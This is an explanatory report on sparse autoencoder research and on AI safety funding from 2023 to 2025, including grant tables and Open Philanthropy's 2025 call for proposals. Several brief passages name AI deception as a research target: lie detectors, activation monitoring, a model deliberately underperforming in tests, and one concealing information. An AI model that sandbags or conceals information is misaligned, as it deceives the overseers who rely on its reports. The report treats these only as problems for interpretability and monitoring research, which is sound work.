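OpenAI's researchers published *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* a few weeks later. Their largest dictionary had 16 million latents and was trained on activations from GPT-4. They put more effort than Anthropic into measuring dictionaries systematically. For example, they checked whether a dictionary contained latents for concepts they expected to find, whether simple explanations could predict when latents were active, and whether each latent affected only a few of the model's predictions. Larger dictionaries generally did better. They also compared several dictionary designs on GPT-2 and GPT-4. The two sets of comparisons agreed, but the researchers reported less confidence in those on GPT-4.

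*Gemma Scope* mattered more for the access it gave researchers than for any single finding. Google DeepMind published more than 400 sparse autoencoders, covering every layer of the two smaller Gemma 2 models and some layers of the largest. Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 were proprietary, so outsiders could not experiment with the dictionaries' latents inside those models. *Gemma Scope* let academics and independent researchers, the people philanthropic funders usually supported, work on a reasonably capable model without paying to train the dictionaries first. The release also made criticism easier, because anyone could test the same autoencoders on their own tasks.

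### The new variants

Several groups changed the design of sparse autoencoders in 2024, usually to fix a particular fault.

The first fault was shrinkage. The simple sparse autoencoder is trained with a penalty on the size of every latent's value, which makes the values too low. In the triangle example, a single feature of strength 1 produced a latent of 1, with no error and a penalty of 0.1. If a bias lowered the latent to 0.95, the squared error would be 0.0025 and the penalty 0.095, for a total loss of 0.0975. Training therefore pushes the latent to a value 5 percent too low. Templeton and colleagues believed that shrinkage significantly harmed their dictionaries.

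Google DeepMind's gated sparse autoencoder uses one part of its encoder to decide whether a latent is active and another to estimate how strongly. The simple encoder does both together. The penalty applies only to the first part, so it doesn't push the strength estimates down.

The JumpReLU variant, also from Google DeepMind, achieves something similar with a threshold. Suppose interference gives a latent a value of 0.2 when its feature is absent. A simple encoder can cancel it with a bias of −0.2, but this also reduces a correct value of 1 to 0.8. JumpReLU sets values below the threshold to zero and leaves those above it unchanged, so the 0.2 becomes 0 and the 1 stays 1. Its training penalty counts the active latents instead of adding up their values. *Gemma Scope* used this design.

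OpenAI used TopK, which keeps the k largest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero. Researchers can choose the number of active latents directly. TopK also needs no sparsity penalty, so it avoids the shrinkage that the penalty causes. But it gives a full stop as many latents as a difficult technical term. A later version, BatchTopK, fixes only the average number across a batch of tokens.

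Transcoders are meant to explain computations as well as activations. A transcoder is trained to predict the output of a layer of neurons from its input, using a few active latents. This gives researchers a readable substitute for the layer's computation and lets them trace connections from the latents of one layer to those of another. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda used transcoders this way in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024). Their work was closer to Olah's original request for algorithms than a dictionary of activations was.

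In October 2024, Anthropic introduced crosscoders, which deal with features spread over several layers. Training does not specifically push a model to keep a feature in one layer, and Templeton and colleagues suspected that many features in large models were "smeared" across neighbouring layers. A separate autoencoder for each layer would find a partial or duplicate version of such a feature in each layer. A crosscoder uses one set of latents to reconstruct several layers at once, so a feature that persists through them can have a single latent.

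### Faults that remained

As a dictionary grows, one latent often splits into several more specific ones, which is called feature splitting. In a dictionary of 512 latents, Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. In a dictionary of 4,096, they found three. One preferred letters, another preferred digits, and the third responded to base64 that encoded ordinary text. In Templeton and colleagues' work, a single latent for San Francisco became two and then eleven in larger dictionaries.

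The new latents can be real discoveries, since nobody had expected a small model to distinguish between kinds of base64. Bricken and colleagues therefore saw small dictionaries as useful summaries of larger ones. But splitting makes it hard to claim that any dictionary contains the model's true features. When Cunningham and colleagues varied the strength of the sparsity penalty, accuracy and sparsity traded off smoothly, with no setting that stood out as natural. They considered this some evidence that there is no single correct way to decompose the activations.

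In **feature absorption**, a latent with an apparently clear meaning can fail to activate in cases where it should. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this in *A is for Absorption*, using the first letters of words. A latent that seems to mean "starts with S" may not activate on "short" because a latent specific to that word encodes that information instead.

The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" are features with directions at right angles, and that both have strength 1 when the word "short" appears. Two separate latents would each have a value of 1, for a total of 2. A single latent that points halfway between the two directions would need a value of only √2, or about 1.41, to reconstruct the same activation. With α = 0.1, the penalty falls from 0.2 to 0.14 and the reconstruction is equally good. The "starts with S" latent can remain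 active for other words and learn to switch off for this one. (The encoder has to use different directions from the decoder for this to work, as it does in Anthropic's dictionaries.)

Absorption is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a latent as a detector. A latent for deception could stop activating on one common kind of lie, and a researcher who read only the texts that activated it could not notice.

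Some latents go dead during training, meaning they stop responding to anything. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it was inactive on a sample of 10 million tokens, though a few of these may have represented something very rare. Only 2 percent of the latents in their smallest dictionary were dead, but 65 percent were in their largest, which left about 12 million working latents out of 34 million. OpenAI's researchers reported in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that they removed almost all dead latents by adding a loss term that trains them to reconstruct what the working latents miss. This was probably the easiest fault to fix with better engineering.

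No dictionary reconstructed its model's activations completely. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations in one layer of Pythia-70M with their reconstruction, the model's perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between, rose from 25 to 40. Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries left up to 35 percent of the variance in the activations unexplained. When OpenAI's researchers substituted the reconstruction from their largest dictionary, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

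In *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological* (2024), Gurnee found that replacing GPT-2's activations with their sparse autoencoder reconstructions changed the model's predictions much more than random errors of the same size did. The part that the dictionary leaves out must therefore contain something the model uses, and an auditor who reads only the latents will not see it.

The dictionaries also missed whole concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60 percent of them in their largest dictionary. The main reason seems to be that some concepts are rare in the training data. They estimated that a concept which occurs once in a billion tokens would get its own latent only in a dictionary with about a billion working latents. A concept without its own latent can still be represented by a combination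 of others, as latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Even so, Templeton and colleagues thought they might be orders of magnitude short of finding all the features in the one layer they had studied. They expected that finding every feature in every layer by the same method would take much more computing power than training the model had. Although the method had scaled, enumerative safety was still a distant prospect.

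### What researchers measured

The standard measurements were the number of latents active on each token, the accuracy of the reconstruction, and ratings of the latents by people or language models. Each can improve without making the dictionary more useful. Templeton and colleagues tried a different sparsity penalty that improved their numerical measures but made the latents harder to interpret, and they didn't know why. OpenAI's comparison of designs on GPT-4 showed that the size of the reconstruction error does not determine how much it disturbs the model's predictions. TopK disturbed them less than the alternatives did at the same sparsity and error.

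More importantly, most ratings measured specificity, which is whether the concept is present when the latent is active. They gave much less information about sensitivity, which is whether the latent is active whenever the concept is present. Bricken and colleagues could check sensitivity for Arabic script, because a computer can recognise it, and found that their latent missed some Arabic tokens that other latents covered. Templeton and colleagues had no reliable way to do the same for abstract concepts. They offered only a basic check that the Golden Gate Bridge latent responded to the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. Sensitivity may matter more for safety monitoring, because an auditor can investigate a false alarm but won't be alerted to a lie that the latent missed.

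The researchers mostly did not test their dictionaries against a strong baseline on a downstream task. Templeton and colleagues came closest, in a few case studies where they computed a difference-of-averages direction, for comparison, from the same handful of examples they had used to find a latent. They could not interpret any of these directions from the texts that activated them most, and in most cases could not use them to steer the model as intended, even where the latent had worked.

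That result favours sparse autoencoders when there are almost no examples. It gives a funder little evidence about monitoring a commercial model for a known danger, because a company could collect thousands of labelled examples and train a good linear probe. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that they had not rigorously compared their latents with other steering methods, and Anthropic did not publish a more systematic study of steering until October 2024. Templeton and colleagues also argued that researchers need to train a dictionary only once and can then reuse it for many concepts, but they wrote that it remained to be seen whether the better results with few examples were "a compelling advantage in practice".

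## Grants and calls for proposals in 2023 and 2024

AI safety funders' records contain only weak evidence that they moved money into interpretability after the first dictionary-learning results. Open Philanthropy kept funding interpretability, but it put far more money into tests of what AI models can do. The grants that named sparse autoencoders were small, and a leading researcher in the field chose several of them.

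### Open Philanthropy's interpretability grants

Six of Open Philanthropy's interpretability grants from 2023 and 2024 have known dates. The details come from Open Philanthropy's own notices, its main funder Good Ventures, and Longterm Wiki, a website that compiles grant records.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Stated purpose | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | FAR.AI | $100,000 | A neural network architecture that is easier to interpret | Longterm Wiki |
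| June 2023 | Apollo Research | $1,535,480 | Start-up costs, for work on evaluating models with a focus on interpretability and deception | Good Ventures |
| September 2023 | Northeastern University | $116,072 | A postdoctoral position for Sam Marks in David Bau's laboratory | Open Philanthropy |
| January 2024 | Harvard University | $1,000,000 | Research by Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas on how far language models have internal models of their users and of themselves | Good Ventures |
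| May 2024 | Northeastern University | $1,095,017 | Bau's research on interpreting large language models | Longterm Wiki |
| September 2024 | Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group | $737,000 | Research led by Atticus Geiger, open course materials and a mentorship programme | Good Ventures |

The three grants from 2023 probably came too early to be a response to the dictionary-learning papers, which appeared that September and October. The three from 2024 total $2.8 million, but their descriptions don't mention sparse autoencoders or dictionary learning. The Harvard grant is for a question about what models represent, which researchers could also study with linear probes. Geiger's grant pays for teaching as well as research. A month after the award, Geiger said in a talk, *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up* (2024), that interpretability might help people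 predict, control and understand models, but that there might be problems with how researchers were pursuing it.

Bau's grants allow the closest comparison of funding before and after the first results. His two-year grant of May 2024 was nearly twice as large as the two-year grant that Open Philanthropy recommended in November 2022 for the same subject. The increase is consistent with growing interest in interpretability, but it could also reflect growth in his laboratory's staff.

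Several other grants are harder to date. In the largest, Open Philanthropy gave $2,642,273 to EleutherAI, a research group, so that Nora Belrose could study interpretability for four years and hire others to help. The grant description doesn't give a start date. Open Philanthropy also made two grants totalling $1,557,000 to Timaeus, which uses a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to study how training shapes a network. Timaeus calls its approach developmental interpretability, which differs from dictionary learning.

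Some time after June 2023, Open Philanthropy gave Apollo Research another $2,178,700 for general support. The description of Apollo's first grant had singled out interpretability and the detection of deception, while the new description listed capability evaluations first, then interpretability research and governance. The change may reflect Apollo's plans more than its funder's wishes, but it matches the direction of Open Philanthropy's other spending.

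These grants, plus $230,000 that Longterm Wiki lists for the company Leap Labs, total about $11 million. There may be other grants, and part of Apollo's money went to different work. For comparison, Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety team spent roughly $25 million on benchmarks for AI agents in 2024 alone, according to Open Philanthropy's review of that year. The review gives no figure for interpretability, which it describes as "ongoing work".

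### Thomas Barnes's count

In October 2024, Thomas Barnes published *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, based on a few hours of work with Open Philanthropy's grant database. He found $28 million in technical AI safety grants for 2024, 68 percent of it for evaluations and benchmarks. The remaining $9 million or so went to interpretability, robustness, value alignment, forecasting, researcher training and other work.

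Barnes also compared the years with evaluations left out:

| Year | Technical AI safety grants, excluding evaluations |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $62.1 million |
| 2023 | $43.4 million |
| 2024 (projected) | $10.8 million |

The fall over two years was 83 percent, and most of it came between 2023 and 2024, when sparse autoencoders were attracting the most excitement. If Open Philanthropy had wanted to fund the method heavily, the money should have appeared here.

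Barnes's written findings don't separate interpretability from the other research areas, so they don't show whether its funding fell as fast as theirs. The three dated grants from 2024 allow a rough estimate of its share. If all three were in the database by October, interpretability received about 10 percent of the $28 million, and nearly a third of the money that didn't go to evaluations. Interpretability could therefore have been favoured even as the total budget shrank.

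Barnes downloaded the list of grants, kept those in the category "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", and removed those for policy work. He then sorted the rest by research area, usually from the name of the grant alone. He acknowledged that there were "definitely errors". For example, a reader could not tell from the title "Apollo Research — Startup Funding" that the recipient planned to work on interpretability.

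The category also excludes grants from a separate Open Philanthropy team that funds researcher training. These grants support programmes such as MATS, which pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, and Open Philanthropy credits graduates of these programmes with contributions to interpretability. Leaving the grants out understates the funder's support for interpretability, although a training grant doesn't show which methods the students will use.

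The size of the 2022 peak is also doubtful. Open Philanthropy's technical safety team put its own grants that year at about $25 million, less than half of Barnes's figure, even though his excludes evaluations. Barnes may have counted grants that the team classified differently. A fall from $25 million to $10.8 million would be at most 57 percent, which is still large, but the evidence doesn't support a figure as precise as 83 percent.

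Barnes's total for 2024 was certainly too low for the whole year, because two months remained when he made his count and Open Philanthropy had not yet listed some approved grants on its website. Open Philanthropy's later figure of $25 million for agent benchmarks is $6 million more than Barnes had found for all evaluations. Adding his projection for everything else gives about $36 million. The database also generally omits money that other donors give on Open Philanthropy's advice. The later totals of $40 million and $50 million for 2024 are therefore compatible with his count, although $50 million probably also requires a broader definition of technical safety.

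Benchmarks for AI agents received $25 million, at least half of the money on either total. This leaves at most $15 million or $25 million for other technical work, depending on the total. Compared with Barnes's figure for 2022, funding for that work fell by at least 76 or 60 percent. Compared with the team's own estimate for 2022, the higher figure could mean that it did not fall.

### A change of priorities or a shortage of staff

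Open Philanthropy's calls for proposals suggest that it deliberately prioritized evaluations. In a newsletter from around the end of 2023, it announced two calls, one for benchmarks that test AI agents and one for research on the real-world effects of language models. It described both as a response to "surprisingly rapid progress" in language models. Neither call was about interpretability, although both came soon after the first dictionary-learning papers.

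Barnes attributes most of the evaluation grants he found to the benchmark call. The large ones included $1,721,079 to the University of Maryland in October 2024 for a cybersecurity benchmark, according to Good Ventures. That was more than twice the grant to Geiger's group a month earlier.

Barnes worried that evaluations would help people understand very well when dangerous AI systems appear without preventing anyone from building them. The counterargument is that clear evidence of what a model can do makes companies and governments more willing to pay for safeguards. Open Philanthropy wrote that the American and British governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were already using some of the benchmarks it had funded. Nobody could make a comparable claim about sparse autoencoders in 2024, because researchers had barely begun to test them on practical tasks.

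Another explanation for the small sums is that Open Philanthropy had too few people to make technical grants. Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal ran the 2021 call. Beckstead left that year, as did the others who worked on technical safety grants full time, and Bergal later moved to the team that funds training. Ajeya Cotra took over technical grants in late 2022 and spent her first months on researchers who had lost funding when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. For much of 2023 she was the only person at Open Philanthropy whose main job was to fund technical research. She held off on open calls because she would not have had time to read the applications.

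Shortly before the February 2025 call, Peter Favaloro, who was setting up a second technical grantmaking team, wrote that a lack of grantmaking capacity had held back technical safety grants too much over the previous year or two, partly because Open Philanthropy had trouble hiring technical grantmakers. The grant to Leap Labs illustrates this shortage, since Open Philanthropy made it primarily on the recommendation of an outside adviser.

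Favaloro also said that when Open Philanthropy looked for opportunities it was missing, it was somewhat surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to fund. More staff might therefore not have led to many more interpretability grants. But the staff shortage may have partly caused the lack of projects, since researchers have less reason to develop large proposals when the biggest funder has no open call for them.

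The shortage began before the first dictionary-learning results, so it says nothing about what Open Philanthropy thought of them. It can explain why the total was small and why there was no broad call like the one in 2021. It does not explain why Open Philanthropy used its limited capacity for a call on benchmarks. That was a choice, although practical considerations may have influenced it. A benchmark is a well-defined product that can absorb a lot of money, so a small team can probably spend more on benchmarks per hour of its own time than on open-ended research. (This is an inference. Open Philanthropy's stated reason was the speed of progress in AI.)

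Open Philanthropy most likely still valued interpretability but considered measuring dangerous capabilities more urgent. Nothing in these grants suggests that it had lost confidence in sparse autoencoders, or that it had ever invested heavily in them.

### The call from OpenAI and Eric Schmidt

The largest open call that asked for interpretability research was OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*. In December 2023, OpenAI partnered with Eric Schmidt to offer $10 million for research on keeping superhuman AI systems safe. At least half of the money came from Schmidt Futures, one of his philanthropic organisations, according to the Effective Altruism Forum page *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants*.

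OpenAI offered grants of $100,000 to $2 million to academic laboratories, nonprofits and individual researchers. It also offered graduate students a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. Applicants needed no experience in alignment, and OpenAI promised an answer within four weeks of the deadline.

In its call for proposals, OpenAI described three research directions in detail. One was weak-to-strong generalization, the study of how a capable model behaves when a weaker supervisor trains it. Another was scalable oversight, the use of AI systems to help people judge the work of other AI systems. The third was interpretability, where OpenAI asked how researchers could understand the insides of models and whether they could use that understanding to build "an AI lie detector".

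In his 2021 prompt for Open Philanthropy, Olah had also raised deception, but he asked applicants to work towards a complete mechanistic understanding of a network. OpenAI did not require this. Its announcement didn't mention sparse autoencoders or linear probes, and a linear probe trained on true and false statements could have qualified as easily as a sparse autoencoder. The announcement shows that OpenAI was interested in what interpretability might do for safety but had not committed to a method. By naming a lie detector, OpenAI also came closer to asking for a downstream task than Olah had in 2021.

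The programme supports the idea that interest in interpretability was growing, but it is poor evidence about independent funders because OpenAI ran it, and six months later OpenAI's own researchers published their sparse autoencoders for GPT-4.

### Small grants that named sparse autoencoders

The clearest financial support for the method came from the Long-Term Future Fund and Manifund. In the Long-Term Future Fund's report on its grants from May 2023 to March 2024, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues list two grants from October 2023: $40,000 for Logan Smith to continue work on sparse autoencoders, and $35,923 for Hoagy Cunningham, first author on the September 2023 paper, to work on the same project. Together, the two grants made up 1.2 percent of the money the fund recommended in the period.

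The fund had, however, supported Smith for two years, at $40,000 every six months, and began paying him long before anyone could point to a successful result. Linchuan Zhang, the report's main author, thought that the work on sparse autoencoders by independent researchers and Anthropic was among the most meaningful advances in AI safety and interpretability in 2023, though he noted that he was not an expert. A senior figure in the field who read a draft objected that Anthropic's work was much more valuable, because only Anthropic had provided enough evidence to make the method worth extending. Zhang found this plausible but was not fully convinced.

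The list also shows a modest shift towards interpretability after the first results. Grants with descriptions that concern interpretability made up about a quarter of the money from May to September 2023 and a little over a third from October 2023 to April 2024. Without one anonymous grant of $275,000 for an interpretability research platform, the later share is about 30 percent. The fund was also spending less overall. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported recommendations of $13.0 million over the previous 16 months, or about $810,000 a month, compared with about $570,000 a month in the later period.

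Neel Nanda was one of Manifund's regrantors. Manifund lists three of his grants for sparse autoencoders, apparently from the first half of 2024:

- $55,000 for four to six months of independent research on improving them
- $11,000 for research on understanding their latents by tracing circuits
- $4,000 for training good open-source ones.

These grants specify the method, but Nanda led Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team and had co-written the paper on transcoders. His choices are good evidence of what a leading researcher believed, and weaker evidence of what Manifund or its donors believed.

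Individual regrantors on the platform could act quickly on their enthusiasm, but their interpretability funding did not go only to sparse autoencoders. In late 2023, four regrantors other than Nanda backed a different approach, giving a total of $143,200 to the people who became Timaeus, according to Jesse Richardson's *Reviewing AI safety regranting*. That was about twice as much as Nanda's three grants combined.

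Small sums could still matter a great deal, because a stipend covered most of what the early research required. Scaling the method to models such as Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 was expensive, and AI companies paid for that themselves, using their own staff and computing power. A comparison of grants therefore leaves out much of the money that went into sparse autoencoders in these years and understates the companies' commitment.

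The laboratories had grounds for optimism by then. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for July 2024, Olah described "The Next Five Hurdles" and contrasted them with the problems he would have called the field's main ones a year earlier. A sceptic in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a written debate from December 2023, was less confident, saying that the dictionary-learning results had improved their view of the field but that it still seemed very far from being useful.

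The Long-Term Future Fund was unusual in explaining publicly how the results had affected its grants. The fund, which tries to pay for neglected work, raised its standard for mechanistic interpretability proposals, a change that Zhang and colleagues called mild to moderate. They remained broadly optimistic about the research, but said that recent advances had helped to attract other funding and jobs to the field, so the fund's money was less necessary there and could encourage work on other approaches. Zhang also believed that Anthropic had hired some of the independent researchers whom the fund had supported to work on sparse autoencoders.

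## The February 2025 Open Philanthropy call

Open Philanthropy published its next broad call for technical AI safety research on 6 February 2025, more than three years after the one for which Olah wrote the interpretability part. Jake Mendel, Max Nadeau and Peter Favaloro ran the new call. They expected to spend about $40 million over five months, and more if the applications were good enough. That matches the lower of the two totals later given for Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants in all of 2024.

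Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) covers 21 research areas. The grantmakers most wanted to fund eight of these and set a high bar for three. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest. Grants would typically be between $50,000 and $5 million. The announcement, *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP* (2025), described the call as partly an experiment to gauge demand for funding.

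Seven of the areas come under "model transparency", the heading closest to what Olah had asked for. One has a star, five have no mark, and one has a dagger. By comparison, four of the five areas in adversarial machine learning, where one team tries to make a model misbehave and another tries to prevent it, have stars. Interpretability had a large place in the call, but most of its areas were not among those the grantmakers most wanted to fund.

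### Useful tasks and strong baselines

The starred area is called "applications of white-box techniques". According to the *TAIS RFP* (2025), its detailed guide for applicants, Open Philanthropy wanted this work because the tasks are worth doing for their own sake and because attempting them is a good way to develop better white-box methods. The grantmakers thought partial understanding of a model could already help reduce risk, even though nobody was close to rigorously understanding everything important inside one.

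They suggested several tasks:

- steering a model's behaviour
- getting a model to show its full abilities in a test, including when it is deliberately underperforming
- finding inputs that make a model misbehave
- removing a piece of knowledge from a model completely
- building probes that still work on unfamiliar data
- estimating the probability of very rare outputs.

The only eligibility rule was that projects had to compare the strongest white-box and black-box methods available for their task. For steering, this meant comparing the new technique with prompting and, where appropriate, with further training of the model. The grantmakers also wanted applicants to state what data and model access each method could use. Without these details, a comparison can be unfair to either method. For example, a method that needs no labelled examples may look weak beside one that had thousands.

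One of the guide's examples is a study by Wu and Hilton on estimating the probability of rare outputs. They compared importance sampling, a black-box technique, with activation extrapolation, a white-box one. Importance sampling picks inputs that are more likely to produce the output, then corrects for that bias. Activation extrapolation works from the distribution of the model's activations. Importance sampling did better. Even so, Open Philanthropy starred a separate area on this problem and was particularly interested in improving activation extrapolation, because it might still work for behaviour too rare for importance sampling to find.

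Applicants had to make the comparison but did not have to show that their technique was better. Open Philanthropy expected existing interpretability techniques to fall short of many goals on the list because their explanations do not accurately enough reflect what a model is doing. It therefore also welcomed research on why these techniques fail. It noted that combining white-box and black-box techniques might work better than using either alone.

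The grantmakers also asked researchers to look for situations where white-box steering should have an advantage. One candidate was a model that keeps concealing information even when prompted not to. Another was a task with instructions so long and detailed that the model has trouble following them all. Some researchers believed that steering generalises better than prompting or fine-tuning from a small set of examples, and Open Philanthropy wanted this tested.

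### Alternatives to sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders appear most prominently under "finding feature representations", which has no star. Open Philanthropy called sparse dictionary learning "a significant breakthrough for identifying representations", and then listed its problems. Dictionaries leave errors that seem important and persistent. It is unclear how many latents have a single meaning, and some latents are not the most basic units a model uses. Features may also have a more complicated geometry than a set of separate directions; for example, a model might arrange the days of the week in a circle.

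In its summary of the area, Open Philanthropy describes the focus as "diversifying beyond sparse autoencoders, currently the most widely studied approach". Applicants had to name the blind spot or limitation of dictionary learning they intended to address. The guide suggests three lines of work.

The first is to look for nonlinear features, which a dictionary cannot represent with a single direction. Researchers could train a model in a simple environment where they know what it has to represent, then measure how closely its representations fit the usual assumption that each feature has one direction.

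Another research direction in the call was to look for features that are not sparse. Information about a word's position in a text, for example, is relevant to every token, so a method designed for rare features may handle it badly. Open Philanthropy also asked for automatic ways to merge the very specific latents that the sparsity penalty seems to encourage.

The third is to decompose a model's weights directly. The guide cites Chughtai and Bushnaq's argument that researchers may never find a model's true features by studying the activations of one layer at a time. Weight decomposition comes closest to Olah's request for methods that turn parameters into algorithms.

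The grantmakers preferred new techniques to "hill-climbing", by which they meant small changes that improve an established metric. Thoughtful modifications of sparse autoencoders were still eligible, but all else being equal they were more likely to fund something substantially different. A new activation function that lowered reconstruction error a little at the same sparsity would have been a weak proposal, although much of the field's work in 2024 was of that kind. (The guide cites several of those variants as evidence that many researchers were already working on such improvements.)

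Even a funder who thinks highly of sparse autoencoders could fund other things for that reason. The Long-Term Future Fund had similarly raised its standard for mechanistic interpretability proposals because the field could now attract money elsewhere. Open Philanthropy wanted to avoid too much attention going to "a small fraction of the research landscape". Its preference for alternatives is therefore only weak evidence of disappointment with sparse autoencoders. The list of faults is better evidence, because the grantmakers thought only that incremental improvements might fix them.

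Open Philanthropy asked researchers to compare new techniques with existing ones, where suitable, on SAEBench, a set of tests that Adam Karvonen and others developed for sparse autoencoders. It also warned that a powerful probe can find a concept in activations even if the model has not learned to represent it. Researchers can check for this by training the same probe on random labels, or on the activations of a randomised model. If the probe does nearly as well, its accuracy is weak evidence of what the original model has learned.

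### The other transparency areas

Open Philanthropy also required strong baselines for "activation monitoring", which uses probes to catch a model's bad behaviour while it runs. Researchers with plenty of labelled examples should compare the probe with a version of the whole model fine-tuned on the same labels. If labels are scarce, they might compare it with a model prompted to classify the text. A probe that performs worse than the baseline can still be useful if combining the two works better than the baseline alone. As far as Open Philanthropy knew, nobody had yet shown that probes were useful for realistic oversight. Its suggestions included training probes on sparse autoencoder latents, and it was especially interested in detecting falsehoods.

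Researchers could use toy models, which are deliberately simplified networks, to investigate why feature splitting happens or which kinds of data produce complicated geometry. Olah's aim of fully reverse engineering a network was also still most evident in this area, though only for very small networks.

The grantmakers wanted interpretability benchmarks because researchers had not agreed on how to measure progress or what counts as evidence. One kind of benchmark would use networks built to carry out a known algorithm, so that researchers could check whether an interpretability method recovers it. Ordinary language models lack this ground truth. However, the built networks may be too unlike real ones, so in the guide the grantmakers asked researchers to restrict the networks' internal structure as little as possible.

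"More transparent architectures", which has the dagger, covers attempts to design models that are easier to understand from the start, for example by eliminating superposition. Proposals had to lead eventually to a language model at least as capable as Pythia-70M, the small model on which Cunningham and colleagues had tested dictionary learning. Open Philanthropy wrote that the topic had been more intellectually appealing than tractable, and that its staff might not recognise the useful proposals. It had given FAR.AI $100,000 for this kind of work in March 2023, so the dagger suggests either lower expectations or a more realistic view of its own expertise.

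Sparse autoencoders also appear as a tool in a starred area outside interpretability, on alternatives to adversarial training. In one such method, researchers search for changes to a model's activations that cause bad behaviour, then train the model to resist them. Some of those changes may not correspond to any text the model could read, so one suggested project would use a sparse autoencoder's latents to keep the search closer to realistic activations. For this purpose, the latents would only need to describe the model's activations better than the simple distance limits already in use, and would not need to be a complete or uniquely correct list of its features.

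### Durmus and colleagues on steering and bias

The guide cites only a few results that compare steering by latents with simpler methods. The first comes from Anthropic, which had done most to make sparse autoencoders famous. In *Evaluating feature steering*, published on 25 October 2024, Esin Durmus and colleagues tested whether steering could reduce social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet. They chose 29 of the dictionary's 34 million latents, mostly ones related to bias, neutrality or political views.

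They varied the steering factor, the multiple of a latent's direction that they added to the activations, from −20 to 20. They tested the model with two question sets on general and medical knowledge, and two others that measured nine kinds of social bias and the model's choices on abortion and immigration.

Steering with factors between −5 and 5 did little damage to the model's knowledge for any of the 29 latents, but accuracy fell sharply outside that range. A latent for multiple perspectives gave the best result within the range. At a factor of 5, it reduced the overall bias score by about 3 percent and the age bias score by 17 percent, with no loss of accuracy on the bias questions.

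Other latents behaved less predictably. Raising the factor for "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased gender bias by 10 percent and age bias by 13 percent. A latent for opposition to abortion raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percent, while one specifically about immigrants taking jobs raised it by only 3.9 percent. Durmus and colleagues concluded that the texts that activate a latent do not reliably predict the effect of steering with it. This was a serious problem for steering because Anthropic had named the latents with an automated method that used only such texts.

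Durmus and colleagues compare feature steering with prompting in their *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (2024). They wrote five prompts on each political topic, ranging from strong support to strong opposition. Across the abortion prompts, the share of anti-abortion answers ranged from 12.8 to 83.0 percent. The same prompts also changed the share of anti-immigration answers, which ranged from 16.3 to 51.5 percent.

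The abortion prompts moved answers on abortion by up to 70 percentage points and answers on immigration by up to 35, so the side effect was half the size of the main effect. The anti-abortion latent increased anti-abortion answers by 50 percent (apparently percentage points) and anti-immigration answers by 21.6, so its side effect was 43 percent of the main effect. By this rough comparison, the two methods were about equally precise, and prompting had the larger effect.

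Open Philanthropy's guide overstates the study's result when it says that steering to reduce bias did not outperform prompt engineering. Durmus and colleagues compared steering with prompting only on the political questions, and did not try to reduce the nine kinds of social bias with prompts. They called the comparison experiments limited and wrote that it was "not clear-cut" which method was more effective. The study did give good reason to ask for better comparisons, since steering had required training a dictionary of 34 million latents and showed no obvious advantage over a paragraph of instructions.

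### Karvonen and colleagues on regular expressions

The guide also cites a success for sparse autoencoders. *Sieve* (Karvonen, Pai and colleagues, December 2024) reported that they beat baselines on a practical problem from Benchify, a software company. Benchify used a language model to write fuzz tests, which check a program by running it on many generated inputs. It wanted the tests to avoid regular expressions, a compact notation for patterns in text, because tests without them raised fewer false alarms, but the model kept using them.

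Karvonen and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on three layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model, using a billion tokens of Python code and coding instructions. The training took only about nine hours on an A100 graphics processor. They then used latents that respond to regular expressions to detect when the model was about to write one and to steer it away. They intervened only when these latents were active, which left the rest of the model's behavior largely unchanged.

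The baselines were better than in most earlier demonstrations. Sam Marks, whose postdoctoral position Open Philanthropy had funded in 2023, wrote in *Sam Marks's Shortform* that the company had already tried improving its prompt and asking a second model to rewrite the answers. Karvonen and colleagues also compared their latents with directions from probes they had trained on labelled examples. Marks called the result a big milestone if true, and the first known use of sparse autoencoders on a problem that had come up in practice.

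Marks gave two reasons for the success. First, the probes were at a disadvantage because it was difficult to collect examples that isolated the use of regular expressions from everything else in the code. Second, steering by latents had fewer side effects than changing the prompt, where the instructions were so long that rewriting them to fix one fault led the model to make others.

He was unsure how far either point would generalise. He thought the data were tricky and annoying to collect, but not fundamentally impossible to get. He saw about a 30 percent chance that the researchers had just been unlucky with their probes. He also guessed that larger models would follow long instructions well enough to make the problem disappear.

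In the discussion that followed, other readers suggested a simpler solution. A program can easily recognise regular expressions, so the company could discard any code that contained one and ask the model to try again. A co-author of the study replied that they had not considered this baseline and that it would probably do well. Benchify had not put the steering method into use because it was prioritising other work.

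The omission shows why Open Philanthropy asked for the strongest baselines available. Karvonen and colleagues had compared their method with several alternatives but still missed one that any programmer might try. Their study remained one of the best results for sparse autoencoders on a practical task. Later that February, Kantamneni and colleagues listed it among the relatively few cases where sparse autoencoders had helped with such a task.

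### Why Open Philanthropy asked for baselines

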